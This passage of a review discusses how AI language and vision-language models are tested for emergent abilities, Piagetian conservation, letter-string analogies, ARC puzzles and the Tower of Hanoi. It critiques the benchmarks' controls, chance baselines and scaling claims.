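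Snell and colleagues did not include the comparisons that made Gelman's study informative. One group of models could be fine-tuned on questions in the same format with scrambled answers, to see how much of the improvement comes from learning what a valid answer looks like. Another test would be transfer, for example whether fine-tuning on school maths helps with puzzles that need the same steps but look different. Fine-tuning can also raise scores in trivial ways. Always giving the most common answer in the training material scores 2.6% on GSM8K, and Snell and colleagues had to allow for this kind of gain in their calculations.

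### What "emergent" is left to mean

Part of the dispute is over what "emergence" means. Schaeffer and colleagues took it to mean a sharp and unpredictable change in scores, which is what most people found alarming about it. Some researchers now want evidence about what happens inside the network. Berti and colleagues adopt a proposal by David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell (2025), who argue that no curve of test scores can show whether an ability is emergent. They consider an ability emergent when the network has reorganised itself so that a simpler internal mechanism explains its behaviour, without reference to all the individual weights.

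In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) also thinks the arguments about scoring and training loss miss the point. He calls an ability emergent because it belongs to the network as a whole. For example, a network can recognise cats although no single unit in it can. This is true, but it applies to almost everything a neural network does, so it doesn't help us decide whether a bigger model will suddenly reason better.

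| Who uses the word | What it takes for an ability to be emergent | Can a smooth gain count? |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Smaller models lack it and larger ones have it | Yes, by the wording, though their examples are sudden |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Scores change sharply and unpredictably with scale | No |
| Du and colleagues | Models with higher training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it | Yes, after a flat start |
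| Krakauer and colleagues | A simpler internal mechanism comes to explain the behaviour | Yes |
| Havlík | The whole network has it, and no single unit does | Yes |

In 2026 researchers still disagree about how far scoring explains sudden gains. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes apparent emergence as largely disappearing when answers receive partial credit. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that scoring explains some cases but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in networks' internal states during single training runs. The second view fits the experiments better. Du's flat stretches and Gu's biographies are hard to attribute to strict scoring, even if neither amounts to a new kind of reasoning.

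Researchers agree more about what a good test would look like. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives a testable prediction from the scoring explanation. A researcher would measure the model's confidence in the right answer before the jump, use it to calculate the model size at which the strict score should rise, and compare that with the size at which it does. A sudden change in confidence would count against the explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends varying the instructions and question difficulty, and looking for internal changes that come before the visible jump.

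To show that an internal mechanism produces an ability, a researcher has to interfere with the mechanism and see whether the ability goes away. Researchers have begun to do this for a few abilities. Wei's full list has 137, and Berti and colleagues say that no one has tested most of them this way.

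## Conservation tasks given to vision-language models

Since 2024, researchers have given conservation tasks to large AI models, first in words and then in pictures. The right answer is "the same" in nearly all the descriptions of Piaget's experiments that such models train on, so a model can pass by giving that answer to anything resembling a Piaget task.

In *CogLM*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested language models using only text. They wrote 1,220 multiple-choice questions about ten abilities from Piaget's theory. Of these, 110 were about conservation, such as what happens to the total mass of a stone cut in two. To correct for guessing, they gave one point for a right answer and, on questions with three options, subtracted half a point for a wrong one, so random guessing averages zero. OPT, a 2022 model with 6.7 billion parameters, scored 13.5% on conservation. Three models from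 2023 did much better: GPT-3.5 scored 66%, the largest Llama 2 chat model 68% and GPT-4 90%. Adults scored 98%.

Even with the correction, a model that picks "no change" whenever it can will get full marks on the stone question and every question like it, because "no change" is the right answer to all of them. The GPT-4 result shows that the model could put the rule into words, but not whether a model can tell when the rule applies, which is easier to test with pictures.

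### Three pictures against one

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Luo, Lyu and colleagues (2024) turned Piaget's tasks into a set of pictures for such models, called ConserveBench, in *Vision Language Models Know Law of Conservation without Understanding More-or-Less*. In 39 of the tasks, the model gets three images. The first might show two matching rows of coins, the second a hand spreading one row, and the third the result. The model is told that the images show one continuous process. In another 326 questions, the model sees a single image, like the last of the three, and has to compare two rows or two lengths.

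The team tested 60 models and described the results of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, in most detail. GPT-4o got 38 of the 39 three-image tasks right (97%), but only 31% of the single-image questions. It answered 21 of the 95 single-image questions about number correctly (22%), which is worse than guessing among "this row", "that row" and "the same".

In all 74 of its mistakes on those number questions, GPT-4o chose the denser row, whereas children who fail choose the longer one. Luo and colleagues did not know where the models' preference came from. It may come from the training examples, since Shultz's small networks lost their length bias when he trained them on rows that varied in density. Crowded groups in photographs may usually contain more things, but this is a guess.

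Luo and colleagues concluded that the models know the law of conservation without having the ideas of more and less that it seems to require. The models may instead have recognised Piaget's experiment and answered accordingly. The quantity stayed the same in all 39 three-image tasks, so a model that always answered "the same" would have scored 100% and beaten GPT-4o. GPT-4o did not always answer that way, since it usually gave a different answer for the single pictures of number, where "the same" was also correct. But a hand moving coins, together with a sentence about a continuous process, makes a scene much easier to recognise as Piaget's experiment. The three-image tasks included no control items, so the study can't separate recognising the experiment from reasoning about the coins.

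### A matched control for every task

Three of the same researchers then worked on a larger test, ConservationBench, presented in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026). It pairs each of 192 filmed conserving tasks, 48 each for number, length, liquid and play dough, with a control in which the quantity really changes. In the number control, the experimenter spreads out a row of coins and adds one. The length control uses straws that can extend. In the other two, the experimenter leaves some liquid in the first glass or keeps some dough in one hand.

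Each question has three options, for example "the upper row has more", "the lower row has more" and "they are the same". The models saw still frames taken from the videos. The team varied the number of frames, the method of selecting them and the wording of the instructions, which gave 60 versions of each video and 23,040 questions in all.

Six people answered a sample of the questions and got 98% right. The team left out a seventh, who had answered a long run of questions no better than chance. The 112 models' average scores ranged from 20% to 69%. The table shows the five best models and one very small one, all released in 2025.

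| | Conserving items | Control items | Average | Both items of a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6% | 98.2% | 98.4% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 94.3% | 43.9% | 69.1% | 41.2% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision (ByteDance) | 83.0% | 46.4% | 64.7% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 91.5% | 35.8% | 63.7% | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 75.4% | 45.4% | 60.4% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (Alibaba) | 64.6% | 52.1% | 58.3% | 31.2% |
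| InternVL3.5-1B-MPO (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | 96.4% | 2.5% | 49.4% | 1.6% |

The small InternVL model, with about a billion parameters, scores higher than GPT-5 and close to the human participants when only conserving items are counted. It almost certainly answers "the same" every time, like Anna in the earlier example.

### What a model can score without looking

Suppose a model ignores the videos. It says "the same" with probability *s*, and otherwise picks one of the other two options at random. Its expected scores are then:

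- conserving items: *s*
- control items: (1 − *s*)/2
- average of the two: (1 + *s*)/4
- both items of a pair: *s*(1 − *s*)/2

| How often it says "the same" | Conserving items | Control items | Average | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 70% of the time | 70% | 15% | 42.5% | 10.5% |
| Half the time | 50% | 25% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| A third of the time (random guessing) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
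| Never | 0% | 50% | 25% | 0% |

The small InternVL model answers "the same" on about 96% of conserving items. The formulas predict that a model with that tendency would get 1.8% of controls and 1.7% of pairs right, close to the small model's actual 2.5% and 1.6%. An older InternVL model with the opposite tendency got 0.7% of conserving items and 51.5% of controls right.

Answering "the same" raises a model's average score, because that answer is right half the time and each of the others is right less often. This is why the small InternVL model ranks 20th of 112 by average score. A model that scores 45% or 50%, above the 33% expected from random guessing, may not be using the videos.

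The pair score is a much better measure, but Luo and colleagues wrongly took chance to be 33.3%, the probability of guessing one question correctly. The probability of guessing both is a third of a third, or 11.1%. Using the 33.3% figure, they found that only three models beat chance and described the 82 models under 10% as well below it.

The score expected from guessing depends a little on how a model guesses. In the liquid and dough controls the amount always goes down, so a model that never said "more" could do better there than the table suggests. But if a model ignores the videos and says "the same" with probability *s*, it can give the right answer to the control with probability at most 1 − *s*. It can therefore expect to get at most *s*(1 − *s*) of the pairs right, which never exceeds 25%. Eight models got more than 25% right, and 27, about a quarter of the models, got more than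 the 11.1% expected from random guessing. A few models were clearly using what the videos showed, though even the best got less than half as many pairs right as people did.

The formulas also change the meaning of the paper's most prominent statistic, a correlation of −0.51 between the 112 models' scores on conserving and control items. Models that did better on one kind tended to do worse on the other. Luo and colleagues took this as a sign that models rely on default answers that fail when the situation reverses. That seems right, but the correlation doesn't mean that learning to conserve makes a model worse at noticing change. If models ignored the videos and differed only in how often they answered "the same", each extra point on conserving items would lower the control score by half a point, and the correlation would be −1. The actual correlation is weaker because some models tell the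 two kinds of item apart better than others.

A model can also get pairs right without considering what the experimenter did. For number and length, it can pass both items by counting the coins in the last frame, as a child can by recounting the rows. In the liquid control, the leftover liquid stays visible in the first glass. The tasks therefore require less understanding of the change than the paper's title implies, which makes the low scores more striking.

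A model's written reasoning sometimes includes the fact that settles the question, but the model does not use it in its answer. On one liquid control, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that both glasses held liquid at the end and suggested that the original liquid had been divided between them. It then compared the levels, found them about equal and answered "the same". Children who argue from the height of the water make a similar mistake, though it leads them to answer "different".

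### Answers without a picture

Luo and colleagues tried to find out why the models tend to answer "the same". With 62 of the models, they replaced every frame with a blank white image and asked the usual questions. In a second version, they sent only the text. The models still mostly answered "the same".

| What the model had answered with the video | Share answering "the same" with blank images | Share answering "the same" with text only |
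|---|---|---|
| "The same" | 85.7% | 73.7% |
| One of the two "more" answers | 71.5% | 69.1% |
| The other "more" answer | 75.4% | 68.2% |

Models that scored well on conserving items also tended to answer "the same" when shown blank images. This link remained when ten models were given the extra option "I don't know", so the forced choice alone does not explain it.

Luo and colleagues also describe the first row as the tasks whose correct answer was "the same", and conclude that models do worse on conserving items with real videos (about 60%) than with blank images (85.7%). That can't be quite right, because a conserving task and its control use the same question. A model shown blank images can't tell them apart and should say "the same" equally often to both. The rows make sense only if they sort questions by the model's earlier answer. In that case, the share of "the same" answers to blank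 images must be between 71.5% and 85.7%, which is still more than 60%. So the real videos do lead some models away from a correct answer, but less than the paper's comparison suggests.

The wording may be part of the reason models tend to answer "same". They are asked whether the amounts are the same, and both wrong answers to a conserving item begin with "No". Asking which row has more, as Piaget did, might produce fewer "same" answers. It is unclear how much of the tendency comes from the phrasing and how much from text about pouring water.

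Conservation tasks are an extreme case of a wider problem with image tests, which is that models can score well without seeing the images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models from 2025 the questions from six widely used tests without the images. The models kept, on average, 70–80% of their usual accuracy and often described details of images they hadn't been given. Some of that is guessing, since one of the tests has only yes-or-no questions and a model would get about half of them right by chance. But the team also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray test, without the X-rays, and it outscored the leading vision models and the radiologists' average on new questions from the same test, which guessing can't explain.

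GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Asadi and colleagues think the model then uses only the obvious clues in a question, but otherwise also uses subtler patterns. If so, asking a model to guess underestimates how much of a test it can pass without the images. The blank images in ConservationBench are the better check because they came with no such warning.

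Their remedy is to delete every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions from each of three tests. After the deletion, GPT-5.1's score on a microscopy test fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The deletion evidently leaves questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, so the new scores may be too low. A matched control avoids this problem because it pairs the same wording with two videos that need different answers.

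Results from two tests show how much the controls matter. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,503 questions about twelve abilities, including conservation, and gave them to more than 200 models. On conservation, people got 89%, and the best of the models they listed, Qwen2.5-VL-72B from early 2025, got 82%. OpenAI's o1 got 78%, GPT-4o 70% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 47%. The same Qwen model seems almost to match people on this test, but it is far behind them on ConservationBench, where it got 90% of the conserving items, 22% of the controls and 17% of the pairs.

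Li and colleagues made control versions of 45 of their questions, across the different abilities. One picture shows a bridge of constant width that looks narrower in the distance, and its control shows a bridge that actually narrows. GPT-4o explained the second as an optical illusion too. Most models beat chance on both the original and the altered pictures, but almost none did about equally well on both, whereas people did.

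Some of their other evidence for a difference between models and people is weaker. They sorted the twelve abilities by Piaget's stages, found that models' scores on early and late abilities were only weakly correlated, and concluded that the models lack the step-by-step structure of human development. But most studies of children have also found low correlations between Piaget's tasks, so this result does not distinguish models from children.

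### Hints, extra frames and a look inside one model

If the models had merely misunderstood the question, clearer instructions should help. Luo and colleagues compared a plain question with three other wordings, which told the model to go through the images in order, told it to describe what happened and then answer, or said that the images showed a continuous process. Saying that the process was continuous gave a small gain over the plain question on number and length. Describing the events first made models reliably worse on those tasks. None of the wordings made a difference for liquid and dough.

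The results for Qwen3-VL agree with this. Alibaba makes each size in an ordinary version and one that writes out long reasoning before it answers, and the reasoning version got fewer pairs right at all four sizes in the study. At the largest size, it got 20% right and the ordinary version got 31%. Part of the gap could come from the scoring, which counts an answer as wrong if the marking program can't match it to an option, and long answers may be harder to match.

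The team also tested 12 models with a definition of conservation at the start of the question. The models still got between 68% and 86% of conserving items right, depending on the quantity, and between 1% and 13% of the controls. Luo and colleagues read this as evidence that the models are not failing because of a misunderstanding. But the definition states that quantities stay the same despite changes in appearance, which is closer to giving away an answer than to explaining the task, and that answer is wrong for every control. A neutral hint would be that the amount may or may not have changed, and that the model should check whether anybody added or removed something.

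The 12 models were also tested on written descriptions of the videos, which another model wrote and people checked. Given only this text, they kept saying "the same" about number and length but switched to saying that liquid and dough had changed. They got 80% of the liquid controls and 68% of the dough controls right, but almost none of the conserving items. Adding the video did not fix the problem. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models fail at reasoning as well as seeing. That conclusion depends on whether the descriptions contained enough information to answer the questions, which would be easy to check by giving them to people. The switch does show that a change of format can reverse the models' default answer of "the same", much as the naughty teddy changed how readily children said that nothing had happened.

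More frames did not help either, and models did about as well with three as with sixteen. The only reliable difference on the liquid and dough tasks was that models did better with seven frames than with nine, which looks like noise. On the same tasks, models did worse with frames that people had picked as the important moments than with frames taken at equal intervals. The 15 best models also showed no benefit from extra frames or better wording, so the weak models' results were not masking a benefit among the strong ones.

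Luo and colleagues then examined the internals of one model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. When it wrongly answered "the same" on a control, it was more confident than when it got a control right. Its later layers also gave more weight to the first frame and less to the later ones. This resembles the child who repeats the first answer without noticing what happened to the row. The pattern comes from only one model, and nobody has yet changed the weighting to see whether the error goes away.

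It is also unclear what training would do. A model called Cosmos Reason, which had extra training on everyday physics and robotics, got almost none of the number controls right and 23% of the liquid ones. Luo and colleagues predict that even training on conservation tasks is unlikely to solve the problem, since such judgments should not need it. The transfer that Gelman found in children is a reason to test this prediction. Researchers could fine-tune a model on pairs about coins and straws, where "the same" is right only half the time, and then test it on liquid and dough.

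### Whether larger models do better

Both groups of researchers argue that scaling, meaning adding parameters, does not produce conservation. Luo and colleagues report that model size accounted for 2% of the variation in scores on conserving items and 24% on controls, as measured by R-squared. They conclude from this that conservation reasoning does not emerge with scale, and that scaling seems to strengthen a bias towards saying that the quantity has changed.

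The first figure is not very informative because the score on conserving items mostly measures how often a model answers "the same". A model with a billion parameters can do that 96% of the time, so there is no reason to expect larger models to do it more often.

The second figure counts against the paper's conclusion. The paper elsewhere describes a bias towards "the same", so better scores on controls mean that models are overcoming it. A model that said "changed" more often would lose two points on conserving items for every point it gained on controls. Conserving scores would then fall steeply as models grew, and an R-squared of 0.02 is no evidence of that. Size seems to help models tell the two kinds of video apart. An R-squared of 0.24 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49, which is substantial for models from many developers with different designs and training data.

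Comparing models within one family removes some of those differences. The table uses the ordinary versions of two of Alibaba's families, both from 2025.

| Model | Parameters | Conserving items | Control items | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 billion | 77% | 14% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 64% | 22% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 32 billion | 82% | 23% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72 billion | 90% | 22% | 17% |
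| Qwen3-VL | 2 billion | 51% | 26% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 4 billion | 49% | 21% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 billion | 53% | 32% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 32 billion | 65% | 52% | 31% |

In both families, the share of pairs answered correctly rises with model size. In the newer family, it stays below the 11% expected from random guessing for models of up to 8 billion parameters, then reaches 31%. Someone who saw only those scores might report an emergent ability. Part of this steep rise comes from the scoring, which counts a pair only if both answers are right, but the score on controls alone also rose from 32% to 52%. With only one model at each size, we can't tell how much of the rise is due to chance variation in training.

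Larger models did not always do better. In the InternVL3 family, the share of pairs answered correctly rose from under 1% at 1 billion parameters to 30% at 38 billion, then fell to 15% at 78 billion. The newer Qwen model with 32 billion parameters also did much better than the older one with 72 billion, so something other than size made a large difference.

Li and colleagues found that scores on conservation, and on six other abilities they class as basic, rose more slowly with model size than scores on later abilities such as mechanical reasoning and tool use. Scores on taking another person's viewpoint fell. This is better evidence that scaling helps some abilities more than others, though the conservation result has the same weakness if "the same" was usually the right answer. The team averaged scores over different orders of the answer options to keep them from falling too low on questions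 with many options, noting that requiring a right answer in every order would make success by guessing almost impossible. The pair score in ConservationBench lowers the odds of guessing correctly in the same way, which the 33% figure does not account for.

Neither study could include the strongest commercial models in its comparison by size, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their models' parameter counts. In ConservationBench, the four models with the highest averages were all commercial, and the largest openly available model in the comparison had about 78 billion parameters. Models that did better on nine other tests of image and video understanding also tended to do better on ConservationBench. Its best scores come from models released in 2025, and stronger models have been released since.

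## Analogy and grid puzzles as tests of abstract reasoning in AI

ConservationBench's control items showed that a model could score above 90% on conserving items by always answering "the same". Researchers have had similar arguments about analogies and grid puzzles, which many treat as purer tests of abstract reasoning. The solver has to find a rule in one or a few examples and apply it to something new. If the puzzle is newly invented, models also should not have seen the answer in training. But in several disputes since 2022, one group has claimed that models can or cannot reason abstractly, and another has changed the test and got a different result.

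### Letter strings in an altered alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees how one string of letters changes and makes the matching change in another. If a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l should become i j k m. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such problems to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Solvers had to write out the answer, so guessing almost never worked. GPT-3's odds of a right answer were 1.76 times the students'. If the students got half of a set of problems right, for example, that ratio would mean GPT-3 got about 64% right.

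Webb and colleagues made some problems harder by adding differences between the two strings, such as reversing the order of the second or doubling its letters. Each added difference cut GPT-3's odds of a correct answer by about half and the students' by about a third. At those rates, GPT-3's lead would almost disappear with two differences, and the students would be ahead with three. GPT-3 and the students also tended to do worse on the same types of problem, with a correlation of .70. GPT-3 also matched or beat students on number puzzles modelled on Raven's matrices, a standard intelligence test. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had an emergent ability to solve analogies, meaning that it could solve them without direct training on them.

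The alphabet is among the most common sequences in text, so GPT-3 might have continued familiar runs of letters without working out a rule. Two groups tested this by changing the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell's *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) gave the solver an alphabet with some letters out of order, or one made of symbols. Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) also used letters further apart. The first item in the table comes from the original study, and the others are invented. In the altered alphabet, b and u have swapped places, so it runs a u c d … s t b v w x y z.

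| Kind of item | Problem | Right answer | Answer from the ordinary alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | a b c d → a b c e; i j k l → ? | i j k m | i j k m |
| Altered alphabet | a u c d → a u c e; r s t b → ? | r s t v | r s t c |
| Altered alphabet, letters two places apart | a c e g → a c e i; o q s b → ? | o q s w | o q s d |
| Symbols in the order % & # @ ! + = | % & # @ → % & # !; & # @ ! → ? | & # @ + | None |

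The altered items work like controls, because a solver who relies on the familiar alphabet gets them wrong. Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* reports that people solved them about as well as the originals, while the GPT models did substantially worse. Hodel and West found the same pattern with GPT-3. Lewis and Mitchell also varied the number puzzles and a set of story analogies, and in most cases people again handled the changes better.

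*Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), by a team that included Han van der Maas and Mitchell, extended the comparison to children. Children and adults transferred their skill with ordinary letters to Greek letters and symbols, in the sense of transfer used in the training studies, but the models did not.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the altered items test more than analogy. A solver already knows that d comes two places after b in the ordinary alphabet, but in an altered one has to find b in the list and count along from it, and language models were known to be bad at counting. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run short programs, which could do the counting, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did.

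The reply's counting explanation fits the items with letters two places apart better than the rest. Lewis and Mitchell had found that the models could usually name the next letter in an altered alphabet, and a model that knows v comes after b in the new order should not need to count to get r s t v. On the other hand, a person working in a strange alphabet can look back at the list as often as necessary, and a program gives the model a similar aid. Numbering the letters in the list would test the counting explanation without giving the model a tool that might do some of the reasoning. If the models still failed, difficulty with counting could not be the reason.

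Both sides now agree that GPT-3 and GPT-4 could not reliably solve the altered problems unaided, but they disagree about whether this failure reflects a weakness in analogical reasoning. The models tested date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones have far surpassed them on other reasoning tests.

### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of 1,000 puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC, which Mitchell's group made in 2023, is an easier set that tests one idea at a time, such as inside and outside or above and below. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that people did much better than GPT-4 on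 ConceptARC.

By 2025 models had closed the gap with people, at least in accuracy. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. The models received each grid as rows of numbers that stood for colours. OpenAI's o3 got 77% of the 480 items right on its first try, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 66% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 60%. People who saw the grids as pictures got 73%.

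Beger and colleagues also asked each model to state the rule it had found, much as Piaget had asked children to justify their answers. They classed each rule as intended by the puzzle's designers, unintended but consistent with the examples, or inconsistent with them. In one puzzle, the answer is the middle colour of a row. Claude's rule was to take the rarest numbers in the row, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and gave the right answer.

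In a row of three colours coded 3, 5 and 8, the middle colour is 5, which is also the second smallest number. If the row is 5, 3, 8 instead, the middle colour is 3, but Claude's rule of picking the second smallest number still gives 5. Somebody looking at the coloured squares would find the two rows equally easy. So the solver's stated rule shows whether it will get the second row right, while a right answer on the first row doesn't.

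According to Mitchell's essay, when models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The breakdown in the paper by Beger and colleagues makes this comparison less clear. About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. But the researchers could not classify the rules for another 19% of people's correct answers, because they were missing or too vague. People therefore gave a recognisably intended rule for about 74% of their correct answers, so the 90% figure must exclude the unclear ones.

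How much better people appear to do than o3 depends on how those unclear rules are counted. If they were all intended rules that people described badly, then people got the right answer for the intended reason on about 68% of all items. If none were, the figure is 54%. o3's figure was about 55%. The true figure for people is probably nearer 68%, since people doing paid online tasks have little reason to write carefully, but the data don't show this.

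The models could also use shortcuts that weren't available to people, who saw a red square and not its code, 2. Beger and colleagues accept that people might use the same shortcuts if they saw the grids as numbers, which nobody has tried. They reply that other researchers had taken high scores on the same number grids as proof of humanlike abstraction, and that the rules the models stated undermine that inference. This answers those claims well, but it doesn't support the conclusion that the models are worse than people at abstraction in general.

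A third difficulty is that a model's stated rule may not describe how it reached its answer. In more than 90% of the cases the team examined, the answer grid matched the stated rule, whether the rule was right or wrong. This is reasonable evidence that the rules are accurate descriptions, although a model could also produce an answer in one way and then write a rule to fit it. The rules also varied between runs, and when the team ran 48 items three times, only about 55% of the items got a rule in the same category every time. It is therefore safer to say that a model often uses shortcuts than that it uses one on a particular puzzle.

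The stated rules also revealed false negatives. When the models received the puzzles as images, o3's accuracy fell to 29% even with programming tools, while Claude scored under 7% and Gemini about 6%. But o3 stated the intended rule on 40% of the items, Claude on 14% and Gemini on 24%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could find the rule and still draw the wrong answer.

Researchers can check whether a model has found a puzzle's rule, without asking it for an explanation, by testing it on more grids. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new puzzles and used it to make 1,600, each with ten test grids. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the openly available models they tried, got 63% of the grids right. Yet even the best model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

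All-or-nothing scoring usually produces some drop from 63%. If a model had a 63% chance on every grid, independently of the others, it would get all ten right on only about 1% of puzzles. If it found the right rule on 63% of puzzles and applied it perfectly, it would get all ten right on 63% of them. The actual result falls between these two figures. The model seems to have a reliable rule for some puzzles. For others, it seems to have a rule that works only on some grids, or one that it applies inconsistently.

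Scores also varied with the concept being tested. Qwen3.5-27B got 83% of the grids right on puzzles about finding a centre, but only 33% on puzzles about counting, its lowest score. The second-best model also scored lowest on counting. This gives some support to Webb's suspicion that counting is a separate weakness that can distort the results of tests meant to measure something else.

Mondorf and colleagues then looked at how the models represented the puzzles internally. Puzzles clustered by what happens to the objects, such as moving, recolouring or removing them, and much less by the concepts the puzzles were designed around, such as inside and outside. So the models had formed abstractions that covered many different puzzles, but not the ones the designers intended.

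Model size explained only part of the differences. Qwen3.5 scored 33% with 9 billion parameters and 63% with 27 billion. But the older Qwen3 scored 10% with 32 billion parameters, so changes in training between the two generations mattered more than size.

### Long puzzles and the limits on an answer

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that a researcher can make longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well with few discs, but as the number grew, their accuracy collapsed to zero, and beyond that point they also wrote less reasoning. Giving them the solution method did not help much. Shojaee and colleagues took this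 as a sign that the models were not carrying out a general procedure.

The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the answer. The table is based on an assumption of about ten tokens per move, and shows how often a solver would finish without a mistake if every move had the same chance of being right.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens to write them | Whole answer right, at 99% per move | Whole answer right, at 99.9% per move |
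|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Almost never | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Almost never | Almost never |

A solver that knows the method but makes one error in a thousand moves would therefore seem to collapse too. This only partly excuses the models, because the test was about following a known method, and a computer program does that without errors.

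Alex Lawsen published a reply within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as its first author. He pointed out that the models could write only a limited number of tokens, 64,000 for some, and that they sometimes wrote that they were stopping because the list of moves was getting too long. When he asked instead for a short program to print the moves for 15 discs, the models wrote one that worked.

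He also found an error in another of Apple's puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Apple included such cases and counted the models as failing them.

The reply explains only part of the collapse. By the estimate in the table, the output limit would not stop a model until about 13 discs, but accuracy had collapsed by about 10. A model that also worked through the moves in its reasoning would reach the limit sooner, but the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder. Neither objection applies to river puzzles that take only eleven moves, and the models often went wrong on those after a few moves.

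A weakness of asking for a program is that the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model can reproduce the solution from memory. A variant with an unfamiliar rule, such as a peg that accepts only some of the discs, would be a better check. Apple's test and Lawsen's also measure different abilities, since a model may be able to state exactly what the steps should be but be unable to carry out a thousand of them without losing track.

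### Test conditions that suit people better than models

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (2024) that researchers misjudge models by treating people as the standard. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for concluding that a model lacks an ability when its failure has another cause, such as a limit on the length of its answer. They call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to deny that a model has an ability because it does the task differently from people.

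The ConceptARC study risks mechanistic chauvinism because it classified rules by whether they matched the designers' intention, although Beger and colleagues say they don't regard the unintended rules as incorrect. One fair test is whether a model's rule keeps working when irrelevant features change. Claude's rule about the second smallest number fails when the colours get new codes, which is a reason to mark it down that doesn't depend on how people think. If a model's strange rule kept working after every such change, rejecting it would be chauvinism.

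Auxiliary oversight is easier to test, because researchers can remove the suspected obstacle. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy did this for knowledge of language in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023). Researchers often test this knowledge by asking a model which of two sentences is better English. Hu and Levy compared the answers with the probabilities the same model gave each sentence, and the probabilities usually showed more knowledge. The answers and probabilities agreed less as the question moved further from simply continuing a text. A model can therefore consistently give the grammatical sentence a higher probability and still answer a question about grammar incorrectly, just as a child may understand conservation but be unable to explain it.

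The psychologist Andrew Lampinen found a different problem with how earlier researchers had compared models with people. They had tested both on sentences such as "The dogs that the farmer near the sheds feeds are barking", where "feeds" has to agree with "farmer" despite the plural nouns around it. The models had done worse, but only the people had received instructions and practice.

In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2024), Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with a few examples, much less guidance than the human participants had received. The models outperformed the people, and also succeeded on sentences with more layers of nesting than the people had been tested on. When he reanalyzed the human results, he found that people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences at the beginning, which suggests that they learned some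 of the ability during the experiment.

The examples might have taught the models the task, a doubt that also surrounded Gelman's training study. But a few sentences in a prompt do not change a model's weights, and it would be hard to succeed on the more deeply nested sentences by copying the examples. Lampinen's case is stronger than the one Lawsen made with his Tower of Hanoi program, because Lampinen tested the models on sentences that went beyond his examples.

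Critics can object, as Larsen did about the search for hidden competence in children, that this line of argument can excuse any failure. The answer in both cases is to require evidence for each excuse. Someone who blames a model's failure on counting should show that the model succeeds when it does not have to count, and that the help it receives does not let it pass control items by a shortcut. Someone who attributes a success to a shortcut needs evidence too. In the letter-string and Hanoi disputes, both sides provided some of this evidence, which makes it possible to say how much of each failure the excuses explain.

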